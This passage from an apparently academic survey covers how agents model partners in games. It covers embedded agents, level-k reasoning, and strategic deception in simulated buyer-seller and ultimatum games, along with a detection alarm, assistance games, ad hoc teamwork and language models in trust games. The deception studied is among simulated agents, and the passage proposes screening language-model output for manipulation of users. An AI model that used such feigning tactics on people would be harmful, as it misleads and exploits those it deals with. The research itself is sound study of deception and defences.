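This can change the best choice. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −1. If an agent assigns probability s to its partner making the same move as it does, and expects the partner otherwise to cooperate half the time, its expected payoff is s for cooperating and 0.75 · (1 − s) for defecting. The agent cooperates if s is above three-sevenths, or about 43%. An agent that considers only what its move causes would defect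 whatever s is, because its move does not affect its partner's.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's plan is then nearly the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar its partner is. An agent's beliefs may still be wrong about moves it never makes. For example, two agents who always cooperate never find out whether one could have defected while the other cooperated. Convergence to an equilibrium based on their true similarity requires further conditions.

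The grain of truth condition is again difficult to satisfy. Meulemans and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can satisfy it. They also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that covers all computable universes as well as universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists, but building one would be much harder.

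They also propose embedded agents as an idealised model of AI agents built on language models, which also use one model to predict both actions and observations. This similarity is not enough to extend the guarantee to those systems, because a trained network would need to give some weight to how its partner really behaves, and a proof about an ideal predictor cannot show that it does.

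## Partners who reason further than the model allows

A level-2 investor has no intentional model of a trustee who reasons as far as he does or further. A trustee who reasons further is hard for him to predict, and her model also contains his. She can therefore work out what he will believe after each of her possible moves and choose the move that leads him to the belief she wants.

Nitay Alon, Peter Dayan and their co-workers have simulated what happens when a partner reasons further than the model allows. They count levels as Hula and colleagues do, starting with a level −1 agent that models nobody.

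### A feigned preference

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange, and the distance is subtracted from her payoff. The seller sees her choice and both distances but does not know her tastes. He then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and she must buy one. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A level −1 buyer takes whatever is best at each stage, a level-0 seller infers her tastes from the first choice, and a level-1 buyer takes his inference into account.

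Suppose the apple is worth 7 to her and is 6 away, while the orange is worth 3 and is 4 away. Suppose also that buyers hardly ever make mistakes and that the seller maximises his expected revenue. If she takes the apple, she gains 1. The seller concludes that apples are worth more than 6 to her, because a naive buyer would otherwise have taken the orange. He charges 6.5 for the next apple, so she gains only 0.5 by buying it.

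If she takes the orange instead, she loses 1. The seller then concludes that apples are worth less than 6 to her and charges 4 for one, so she gains 3 by buying it. Pretending to prefer oranges earns her 2 in total instead of 1.5, and the seller gets 4 instead of 6.5.

A level-2 seller anticipates this. He can work out that a level-1 buyer takes the orange whenever apples are worth less than 7.25 to her, so he learns less from her choice and charges about 4.3 for the apple. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, buyers who reason more deeply make choices that reveal less about their tastes, and suspicious sellers reinterpret or ignore those choices. Both behaviours come from maximising ordinary earnings with a model of the other player, without any built-in preference for lying or doubt.

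### Posing as a random partner

The extra evidence from more rounds does not necessarily help the victim. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

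A level-0 receiver considers three types of level −1 sender and initially treats them as equally likely. One makes random offers regardless of what she does. The other two, called "threshold" senders, try to keep as much as possible but offer more after a rejection. One of them will keep no less than a tenth for itself, and the other no less than half. The receiver should reject low offers from a threshold sender until they improve. Rejecting the random sender's offers achieves nothing, so she should accept any offer above her own minimum.

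The threshold senders follow a softmax rule with a choice precision of 100, so they are about 22,000 times as likely to open by offering nothing as by offering a tenth. This gives the following beliefs after the first offer.

| First offer | Probability from the random sender | Probability from a threshold sender | Belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.99995 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00005 | 99.9% |
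| 0.3 | 0.09 | less than one in a trillion | almost 100% |

A level-1 sender can calculate the same table. He wants the receiver to think he is random, because then she stops rejecting offers. He therefore opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, and once she believes he is random, he drops to the lowest offer she will accept. If he opens with 0.3 and then offers 0.1 eleven times, she ends with 1.4 units and he keeps 10.6. A truly random sender would have given her about 6.

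Eleven identical low offers do not correct the receiver's belief, although they would look suspicious to a human observer. Bayes' rule compares the probability of the exact sequence she saw under each type, and a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence as any other. The repeated offers of 0.1 even strengthen her mistaken belief that the sender is random, because a threshold sender would almost certainly offer nothing after she had accepted 0.3. If the level-1 sender offered nothing in all eleven remaining rounds and she accepted every time, she would still give the random type a probability of 63%.

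A level-2 receiver knows that a strategic sender might open this way, and in the simulations she recognises him and deceives him in turn. For example, a receiver who would accept any offer rejects low ones, as if her minimum were 0.35. The sender models her as level 0, so he takes her for a demanding receiver and, if his own threshold is high, improves his offers. Her extra level reduces his advantage, but he never has to offer more than 0.4, so she still earns less than he does.

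In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) define a policy as deceptive if it earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy, makes the victim consider some wrong type at least as likely as the true one, and leaves the victim with less than she expected. Coaxing that benefits both players therefore does not count as deception, even if it gives the investor a false belief about the trustee.

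### When suspicion misfires

The level-2 receiver does worse when the sender is simpler than she thinks. Alon and colleagues pair her with a sender who plays at random. A level-1 sender would imitate random play, so she suspects a trick and needs five rounds on average to conclude that the sender really is random, compared with two for a level-0 receiver.

She loses little from this delay. She loses much more against a threshold sender at level −1, who opens by offering nothing or almost nothing. A level-1 sender would have opened higher, so her model can explain the low offer only by treating him as random. She then accepts most of his low offers. Because he would improve them only if she rejected them, she never sees the evidence that would correct her. An investor who stops investing too early misses such evidence in the same way.

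A level-0 receiver recognises this sender after one offer. By rejecting offers for about six rounds, she can push the sender who wants to keep half up to an offer of 0.5. She then earns about 3 units by accepting that offer for six more rounds, while the more sophisticated receiver gets very little.

Alon and colleagues call this overmentalising and propose it as a mechanism for paranoia, in which a person reads hostile plans into harmless behaviour. The receiver's response to the random sender fits that description, because she suspects a deception that is not there. Her response to the threshold sender fits it less well, because she does not think he is plotting against her. She thinks that nothing she does will affect him, which is closer to helplessness.

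The level-2 receiver's prior contains level-1 senders and a random sender, but no threshold senders at level −1. A receiver who reasoned just as deeply but kept these simpler types in her prior could avoid this mistake, so it is misleading to blame the loss on too much depth.

When Alon and colleagues make choices noisier by lowering the choice precision from 100 to 1, a threshold sender is only about 1.1 times as likely to open by offering nothing as by offering a tenth, so offers carry little information about intentions. The level-2 receiver then mistakes a random sender for a level-1 sender who chooses erratically, and does not suspect a trick in his offers. Random behaviour makes her suspicious only if she believes a strategic sender would carry out his plan precisely.

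An earlier workshop version of this study, *Between prudence and paranoia*, found similar results in a shorter game with more noise, so the results do not depend on one choice of settings. However, they all come from simulated players. Alon and colleagues propose having people play against computer senders set to different levels of reasoning, and predict that people prone to paranoia will reason too deeply about the simple ones.

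### An alarm for partners outside the model

A receiver who cannot represent a level-1 sender might still notice that no sender she can represent would behave like this one. The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) adds such an alarm to an ordinary I-POMDP agent. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It simulates many games with each type of partner it can model, using its own policy for its own moves.
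2. It checks whether the partner's actual moves are typical of each type. One method compresses the sequence of moves with the file-compression program gzip and compares the result with the simulated sequences. Eleven identical offers compress far better than the offers of a random sender usually do.
3. It checks whether its own total reward is typical of games with that type.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
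5. If at least one type is left, it plans from its beliefs as usual. If none is left, it ignores its beliefs and follows a fixed defensive policy.

The second and third steps detect a mismatch that Bayesian updating did not reveal. A random sender gives the receiver an average of about 6 units over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The sender who opened with 0.3 and then kept offering 0.1 gave her 1.4, more than four standard deviations below that average.

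In the ultimatum game, the defensive policy is to reject every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, so the receiver gains only if the threat changes the sender's earlier offers. Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows exactly how the alarm works. He still pretends to be random, but he has to vary his offers and give her more in total to avoid setting it off. Without the alarm, he kept 40 to 70% more than she expected, depending on his threshold. Adding the alarm cut the ratio of his earnings to hers by more than 40% in the main example.

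The gap can shrink because both players lose, so a smaller gap does not mean the receiver is better off. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of alarm settings. Against a level-1 sender with a threshold of a tenth, some combinations left the receiver's earnings roughly where they were without the alarm, and others cut them by more than half. A level-1 sender who wanted to keep at least half would play only when the alarm was lenient. No combination was best against every kind of sender.

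False alarms are a serious problem with strict settings. In the main example, a type passes the reward check only if the receiver's total lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A sender of that type would fail any single check more than half the time, and one failure rules him out for good. In the simulations, strict settings often ended the game with a sender who really was random. Such a sender cannot respond to the threat, so the receiver loses his offers without deterring anyone.

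The threat also weakens as the game goes on. In round twelve the receiver has no later offers to reject, so the sender can exploit her without fear of the alarm. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some protection against last-minute betrayal. The threat also deters only a sender who knows that the alarm exists. Any other sender discovers it when the receiver stops cooperating, and both then lose the gains they could have made in the remaining rounds.

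The alarm works better in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the players have no joint gains to lose by playing defensively. Alon and colleagues use a game with two possible payoff tables. The row player knows which table applies, and the column player has to guess from the row player's moves.

| Row player's move | First table: left, middle, right | Second table: left, middle, right |
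|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

The numbers are the row player's payoffs. Suppose the first table applies. A level −1 row player expects random replies and plays top. A level-0 column player infers the table from this move and plays middle, so both get 0. A level-1 row player instead plays bottom, as if the second table applied. The column player then plays left and loses 4.

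A level-2 column player anticipates this and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 each time. Without the alarm, the level-1 row player attributes these replies to chance and keeps losing. With it, he notices that no level-0 player would choose right so consistently, and he switches to top, the row with the highest worst-case payoff, 0. The column player answers with middle, and both get 0 again.

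### Unusual but honest partners

An alarm that reacts to untypical behaviour cannot distinguish a deceiver from an honest partner whom the model leaves out. The investor in the earlier example expects a trustee to repay either 90% or 30% of the time. If he meets one who repays 60% of the time, he will typically see 12 repayments in 20 investments. That is more than four standard deviations below the average for the 90% type and almost three above the average for the 30% type. The alarm would correctly signal that his model is wrong, but if he then refused to invest for the rest of the game, he would lose a partner worth investing in.

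An unusually generous partner can also set off the alarm, because the reward check has an upper limit as well as a lower one. An investor who removed the upper limit would miss a trustee who is generous only to prepare a later betrayal. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how well each type fits, which would allow milder reactions to small anomalies.

In the journal version, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by assuming that false beliefs come only from deception, never from a poor prior. The assumption is reasonable in a simulation where the researchers choose all the types, but an investor facing a stranger cannot rely on it. They also mention a gentler response, which is to explore and build a new model of the partner. The investor in the example would keep investing while estimating his partner's repayment rate directly,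 and would soon find that it is about 60%.

Alon and colleagues also suggest checking language models' output in this way, to detect attempts to manipulate users. The check would need a reliable model of what an honest answer looks like in each context. In the ultimatum game, the researchers could simply write down how each honest sender behaves.

### More levels, a mixture of levels, or a wider prior

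A receiver could also protect herself by reasoning one level further than her partner, but he can do the same. In the buyer–seller game, a level-3 buyer anticipates the level-2 seller's scepticism and exploits any opportunities it leaves. Each added level also requires more computation.

Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij simulated four competitive games in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013) to measure the benefit of higher orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. An order-0 agent lacks this ability. Agents of orders 1 and 2 clearly outperformed shallower opponents, but the advantage of a third order was small.

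Deeper reasoning also helps more in some environments than in others. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), by the same researchers, simulated bargaining and found that agents gained little from theory of mind when the situation was predictable, and more when its visible features kept changing. The repeated trust game has the same rules and options in every round, so this result suggests a modest benefit there. But the trustee's aims are hidden and matter a great deal in the trust game, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

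An agent can spread its prior over several lower levels instead of assuming that its partner is exactly one level down. Suppose a level-2 receiver splits her prior equally among random senders, threshold senders and level-1 senders. Level-1 senders never open with an offer of nothing. If the first offer is nothing, she becomes 92% sure, by Bayes' rule, that she faces a threshold sender, and she can start rejecting offers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework already allows such a prior, and Alon and colleagues suggest returning to it, though this takes more computation.

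*Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) points out that an agent that models its partner as a mixture of lower levels can give the best reply to each of them, but only if its beliefs about the partner's level are correct. The mixture excludes partners at the agent's own level or above, so it protects against excessive suspicion much better than against a deceiver who reasons further than the agent.

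Recent models of computer security make opposite assumptions about whether the attacker or the defender reasons further. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) starts from Camerer and colleagues' mixture, but assumes a human defender at level 1 and an automated attacker at level 0. Level 0 is the only level below the defender's, so the defender is certain of the attacker's level. The model doesn't cover a bot that models the defender. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) assumes that the attacker reasons further. Its defender considers only attackers at lower levels, while its attacker responds to a defender at the attacker's own level.

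A wider prior can include the behaviour of a partner who reasons more deeply, without representing that reasoning. Suppose the level-0 receiver assigns 1% probability to a simple program that opens with 0.3 and then always offers 0.1, and most of the rest to the random sender. Each offer that matches the program multiplies its odds against the random sender by 11. After three matching offers, the receiver is about 93% sure she is facing the program, and she has lost only two rounds to low offers.

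She would then also need to know how the program responds to rejection, and a sender who knew her prior would choose a different sequence. Adding more programs would detect more sequences, but each program would get a smaller share of the prior and take longer to identify. Very broad types are also risky, because the random sender was compatible with every sequence of offers and the level-1 sender could easily pass for him.

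## Partner inference when goals are shared or must be learned

A partner who wants the same outcome as the agent has no reason to deceive it, but the two can still fail if their actions conflict. Researchers use several models for agents that must cooperate.

| Model | What is hidden | Whose reward counts | Who computes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | The world and the partner's aims, beliefs and way of reasoning | The agent's own | The agent |
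| Decentralised POMDP | The world and what each agent has observed | One reward shared by all | A central planner, before play starts |
| Partially observable stochastic game | The world and what each agent has observed | Each agent has its own | An analyst looking for an equilibrium |
| Assistance game | What the person wants | The person's | In theory, one planner for both |
| Ad hoc teamwork | How the teammates behave | One reward shared by all | The agent, which cannot instruct its teammates |

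### One team, one plan

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) is a POMDP with several agents. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, where stopping to communicate takes time. Each robot makes its own observations, and both robots' actions affect the box and the reward they share. A planner works out in advance what each robot should do after every sequence of observations it might make. Each robot therefore knows how its partner will react to anything the partner sees, but not what the partner has seen.

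The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. Suppose the two agents in the tiger game shared their winnings and heard only growls. A three-round plan specifies one of three actions for each of seven growl histories (one before the first growl, two after one growl and four after two). Each agent therefore has 2,187 possible plans, and there are about 4.8 million pairs of plans. With four rounds, there are more than 200 trillion pairs.

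In a POMDP, a single belief sums up an agent's history. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that the agents in a Dec-POMDP generally lack such a belief. What one agent should do depends on what its partner will do, which depends on observations the agent never saw.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning for two or more agents over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The proof uses a game about tiling a huge grid. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling, so they can be sure of avoiding it only if they have already agreed on a tiling of the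 whole grid. On a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, choosing the two squares takes 40 steps, but the agents need a plan for more than a million squares.

No algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in polynomial time, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exponential time is enough for an ordinary POMDP. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, when the agents' observations together reveal the state and neither agent affects the other's observations or part of the world.

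If each agent has its own reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. The trust game with a hidden multiplier is an example. Usually no joint plan is best for both players, so analysts look for equilibria, and there may be several.

This problem remains even when agents share a reward. Two people walking towards each other both want to pass, and they succeed if both keep left or both keep right. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating such a team as a single decision-maker gives the correct value of the best plan, but does not determine which of several equally good actions each agent would choose alone. A Dec-POMDP planner avoids this difficulty by instructing both agents, which is impossible if one is a stranger.

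### A machine that does not know its goal

In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this model as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from her behaviour and assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, but in an assistance game she knows that the robot is learning.

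The person and the robot both see the world state s and each other's actions, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, and it never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this two-player game to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". Since θ is the person's only private information, the coordinator's POMDP needs just one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each agent had privately observed. Some optimal pair of plans therefore requires both players to consider only the state of the world and the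 robot's current belief about θ.

The person may have good reason to teach. In one of their examples, she first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of either or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, and making one of each earns 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is just making what she likes best infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore earns her 0.02 less at first, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55,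 although if she were working alone she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Teaching of this kind requires nested reasoning, because the person has to predict what the robot will infer. The robot also has to make sensible assumptions about its teacher. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the teacher did best when the robot expected her to make some mistakes. If the robot expects perfect choices, many different goals may explain the same path equally well.

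Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a kitchen where a person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At every step, she and the robot can each add one unit of any ingredient or wait. Both earn 1 if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise, but she cannot tell the robot which meal that is.

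In the optimal solution, the robot starts with meat. The person then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting contributes nothing to the sandwich, but it lets the robot infer her goal, because she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup. With three ingredients, pairs that acted this way always made the right meal. When the person instead chose ingredients as if she were alone, the pair failed up to half the time.

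The reduction makes the set of actions very large because the coordinator has to choose a rule covering every possible goal. With four actions for each player, there are 64 combinations for two recipes and 16,384 for six. Malik and colleagues avoid this by relying on the person knowing everything. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond, it can calculate her best action for each goal directly and search only over the robot's actions. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

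The same change lets the robot plan for a person whose mistakes follow a softmax rule. In simulations with four recipes, when the person taught the robot, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was not. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach robots this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

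Earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer possible goals, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which extends assistance games to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

The optimal solution assumes that both players follow the same plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to do so. In the kitchen, adding bread to ask for a sandwich would work as well as waiting if both players had agreed on that signal. The model also assumes that the robot shares the person's reward. An investor who assumed this of a trustee would mistake her coaxing for honest communication.

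### Meeting a stranger

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. The problem is usually modelled as a Dec-POMDP in which the designer controls only one of the agents. A good agent earns a high average reward over many teammates it has never met.

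Many such agents keep a belief over a library of partner types. The agent can plan against all the types at once, weighted by its belief. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes another approach, in which the agent uses a strategy prepared in advance for the type of partner it thinks it has met. The types may be purely behavioural, like the subintentional models in an I-POMDP.

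The kitchen illustrates how this approach differs from the others. Three robots have each started with meat, and each assigns equal probability to the person wanting a sandwich or soup. The first has a library of two cooks who act as if they were alone. The sandwich cook starts with bread or meat at random, and the soup cook starts with any of the three ingredients. The second is an I-POMDP robot that models the person as planning around a robot like the first. The third follows Malik and colleagues' solution. We assume that anyone may wait by mistake, with the same small probability whatever they want.

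| Robot | What it tries to find out | If she adds bread | If she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type library | Which stored cook acts like this? | 60% sandwich | 50% sandwich |
| I-POMDP | What does she want, and how does she expect the robot to react? | Almost certainly a sandwich | 50% sandwich |
| Assistance game | Which meal does she want, given the joint plan? | The plan does not cover bread | Almost certainly a sandwich |

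The library robot puts the probability that the person wants a sandwich at 60%, because the sandwich cook adds bread half the time and the soup cook adds it a third of the time. The I-POMDP robot is more confident because its model predicts that a person who wanted soup would have added tomatoes, which would have made her wish obvious to the robot as she imagines it.

The robots' next actions depend on their rewards. After bread, the library robot helps to make a sandwich, and after waiting it has to guess. The assistance robot makes a sandwich after waiting. The I-POMDP robot also helps with the sandwich if it is rewarded for giving her what she wants. If it is rewarded for making soup, it starts on the tomatoes even though it knows she wants a sandwich. A person who knew this would have no reason to signal her wishes.

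The library robot learns nothing when a person waits because it has no type for a person who teaches. Suppose the designer adds two teachers, one who waits to ask for a sandwich and one who adds tomatoes to ask for soup, and gives each a prior of 5%. If the other cooks wait by mistake 4% of the time, seeing a person wait now raises the robot's probability that they want a sandwich to 79%. This small prior is enough only because the designer thought of the right type.

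### Learning the types from play

Designers can't list every kind of partner by hand, so some systems learn how partners behave from data. An early example, Rabinowitz and colleagues' *Machine theory of mind* (2018), trained a neural network to predict what unfamiliar agents would do in small grid worlds after seeing some of their past behaviour. The network observed these agents without having to cooperate with them. A later agent, Hypothetical Minds (2024), uses a language model to suggest descriptions of another player's strategy and favours those that predict the player's behaviour well, so it can come up with a new type of player during a game.

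*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) builds a library for the video game Overcooked, in which two players prepare and deliver meals. The system, called TALENTS, works as follows:

1. A neural network watches AI cooks play together and learns to summarise each cook's play as a short list of numbers, from which it can predict the cook's next actions.
2. The program groups similar summaries into clusters, and each cluster becomes a type.
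3. The agent trains with artificial partners generated from each cluster, and learns how to respond to each type.
4. With a new partner, the agent checks how well each type predicts the partner's actions and responds to the most likely one.

Ordinary Bayesian updating would work badly if the partner changed strategy halfway through. TALENTS therefore uses a method called fixed share, which takes a small part of the belief after each update and divides it equally among all K types:

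w′(c) = (1 − α) · w(c) + α / K

Here w(c) is the updated weight of type c and α is the share. If the learning rate is one, this is Bayes' rule for a partner who has probability α of switching to a new, randomly chosen type after every move.

Suppose an investor uses this rule with α = 0.05 to judge whether he is facing the reliable trustee or the opportunist from earlier, who repay 90% and 30% of the time. After ten repayments, he is 96% sure that the trustee is reliable. If she then starts keeping the money, his belief falls below one half after two betrayals, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would take six. But under this rule he can never become more than about 96% sure of a reliable trustee, however often she repays.

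The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar AI cooks. They compared it with GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into types, and with an agent trained directly with the original cooks. The table gives mean scores and standard errors for the versions that learned from 24 cooks with different habits.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained with the original cooks |
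|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 ± 36 | 574 ± 53 | 470 ± 52 |
| Hallway | 643 ± 81 | 513 ± 34 | 454 ± 87 |
| Ring | 648 ± 17 | 388 ± 17 | 640 ± 28 |
| Forced coordination | 57 ± 9 | 48 ± 3 | 79 ± 9 |

TALENTS did clearly better in the open kitchen, but hardly better than the simplest agent in the ring kitchen and worse in the last kitchen, where each player has separate duties. The researchers think TALENTS got too little practice at succeeding there because it trained with many unhelpful partners. The 12 test cooks were also of the same general kind as the 24 training cooks, which made the test easier.

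The system also played with people in a study of 119 participants. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents, and participants rated it as more trustworthy than the simplest agent. In a separate test, the researchers replaced an AI partner halfway through a game. TALENTS adapted, while a version without fixed share kept playing as if the old partner were still there and earned less.

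The TALENTS paper claims too much when it says that, with a truly new partner, the method will do no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows. The theorem behind fixed share limits the error in predicting the partner's actions, but a small prediction error can still lead to a much worse outcome if it concerns the one action that matters. The paper also acknowledges that TALENTS can generalise only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

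### Does modelling the partner help?

Explicit partner models do not always improve performance. *JaxAHT* (2026) uses several cooperative games to compare a standard reinforcement-learning agent with two agents, LIAM and MeLIBA, that also learn an explicit model of their teammate. It tests up to 140 settings for each method on each task and gives competing methods equal amounts of training.

The three agents did about equally well in a foraging game. In a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, both modelling agents did much worse than the standard one. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than the other two. The researchers suggest that an explicit model of the partner helps in Overcooked because the players need complementary roles, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. In the other games, the standard agent may learn enough about its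 partner without a separate model, and training one may interfere with earning reward.

If this explanation is right, partner models should help in the trust game, where the best investment depends heavily on the trustee. But the benchmark did not test this, because it contains only games with a shared reward.

*JaxAHT* also compares ways of producing training partners, and no method was best on every task. Agents trained with many partners sometimes did better with a particular teammate than an agent trained only with that teammate. This is a problem for agents that use type libraries, since the response stored for a type may be far from the best one even when the agent identifies the type correctly.

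An agent may also score poorly in an unfamiliar kitchen because it does not understand the layout, rather than because of its partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) therefore tests new partners and new layouts separately.

### Type, stance and confidence in a trust game

*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) describes an investor that infers the hidden type of each of four trustees and each trustee's current, also hidden, stance towards the investor. The investor uses active inference, a framework in which an agent updates its beliefs and chooses plans by minimising expected free energy. Each trustee either cooperates or defects, with the following probabilities of cooperation.

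| Type | Trusting | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Reciprocator | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Exploiter | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| Random | 60% | 50% | 35% |

A trusting exploiter and a neutral reciprocator are equally likely to cooperate, so the investor can't tell them apart by seeing only one response. He has to see what happens when their stances change.

The investor starts each round with 10 units and can invest up to five. For each unit invested, he gains half a unit if the trustee cooperates and loses one if she defects, so investing pays in the current round only if the chance of cooperation is above two-thirds. He initially puts that chance at 57.5%. But investing also affects the trustee's stance. After a full investment, a neutral trustee has a 30% chance of becoming trusting and a 10% chance of becoming hostile. If he invests nothing, the chances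 are 5% and 60%. The investor plans four rounds ahead, so he may accept an expected loss now to improve the relationship.

Shah and Pashea's main addition is a separate level of confidence for each trustee. The investor's confidence about a trustee rises when he gave the trustee's actual response a probability above one half, and falls when he gave it a lower probability. Higher confidence makes him choose more decisively among plans involving that trustee, much like a higher choice precision. Reliable defection therefore raises his confidence, just as reliable cooperation does.

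In simulations with 30 random seeds per condition, confidence made the investor's choices more decisive but did not clearly increase his earnings. He earned an average of 2,003 units, versus 1,967 when his confidence had no effect on his choices (95% confidence interval for the difference: −9 to 84). He chose exploiters in 24% of rounds, about the share expected by chance with four trustees.

Shah and Pashea also tested a betrayal, in which a trusting exploiter became hostile in round 31. Her chance of cooperating fell from 70% to 10%, but the investor's earlier confidence continued to influence his choices. Even so, he earned 58 units more than an investor without the confidence mechanism, and his accuracy in identifying type and stance was 16 percentage points higher. Both investors updated their beliefs by the same rule, so Shah and Pashea attribute the better accuracy to the different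 evidence he gathered through his choices.

Every version of the investor inferred the trustees' types, so the study does not show how much that inference helps compared with a simpler rule. The test also favoured the investor, because he knew the exact probabilities in the table and the trustees were scripts that did not reason about him.

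## Language models in trust games and repeated dilemmas

Engineers designed the agents in the previous section to adapt to their partners, whereas large language models learn mainly by predicting text. Researchers test a model by describing a game in words, listing the moves so far and asking for the next one. They can use these tests to check whether the model cooperates, correctly infers what its partner is like, and acts on that inference.

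A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others. In Ray and colleagues' small trust game, a model that invests in every round does well with a reliable trustee without inferring anything. Another model might correctly estimate that the trustee repays only 30% of the time and still invest.

Early studies mostly measured cooperation. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes a 2024 study led by Chengxing Xie in which models played one-shot and repeated trust games as 53 invented human characters and generally sent money. Xie and colleagues judged the models' motives from their written reasoning, which Long and Teplica consider an unreliable guide to why a model acts. Akata and colleagues (2025) studied repeated two-player games in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They found that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection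 after a single bad experience, according to *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Cooperation without inference

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, ran a tournament in which six models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They call it a trust game, though it has no investor or trustee. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, the game continues with a probability that both players know.

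Qwen3-max scored highest, at 1.867 points a round, and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored lowest, at 1.648. Tit-for-tat scored 1.782. Grim trigger, a rule that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game, scored 1.811. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini (1.836) beat both rules.

With these payoffs, the average score of two players is twice the share of cooperative moves, so the players as a group cooperated between 82% and 93% of the time. This does not show that they understood their partners, because a model can score well by cooperating until another player defects. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, a selfish player does best by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is above one third, and the lowest chance that Yue and colleagues report trying was 70%.

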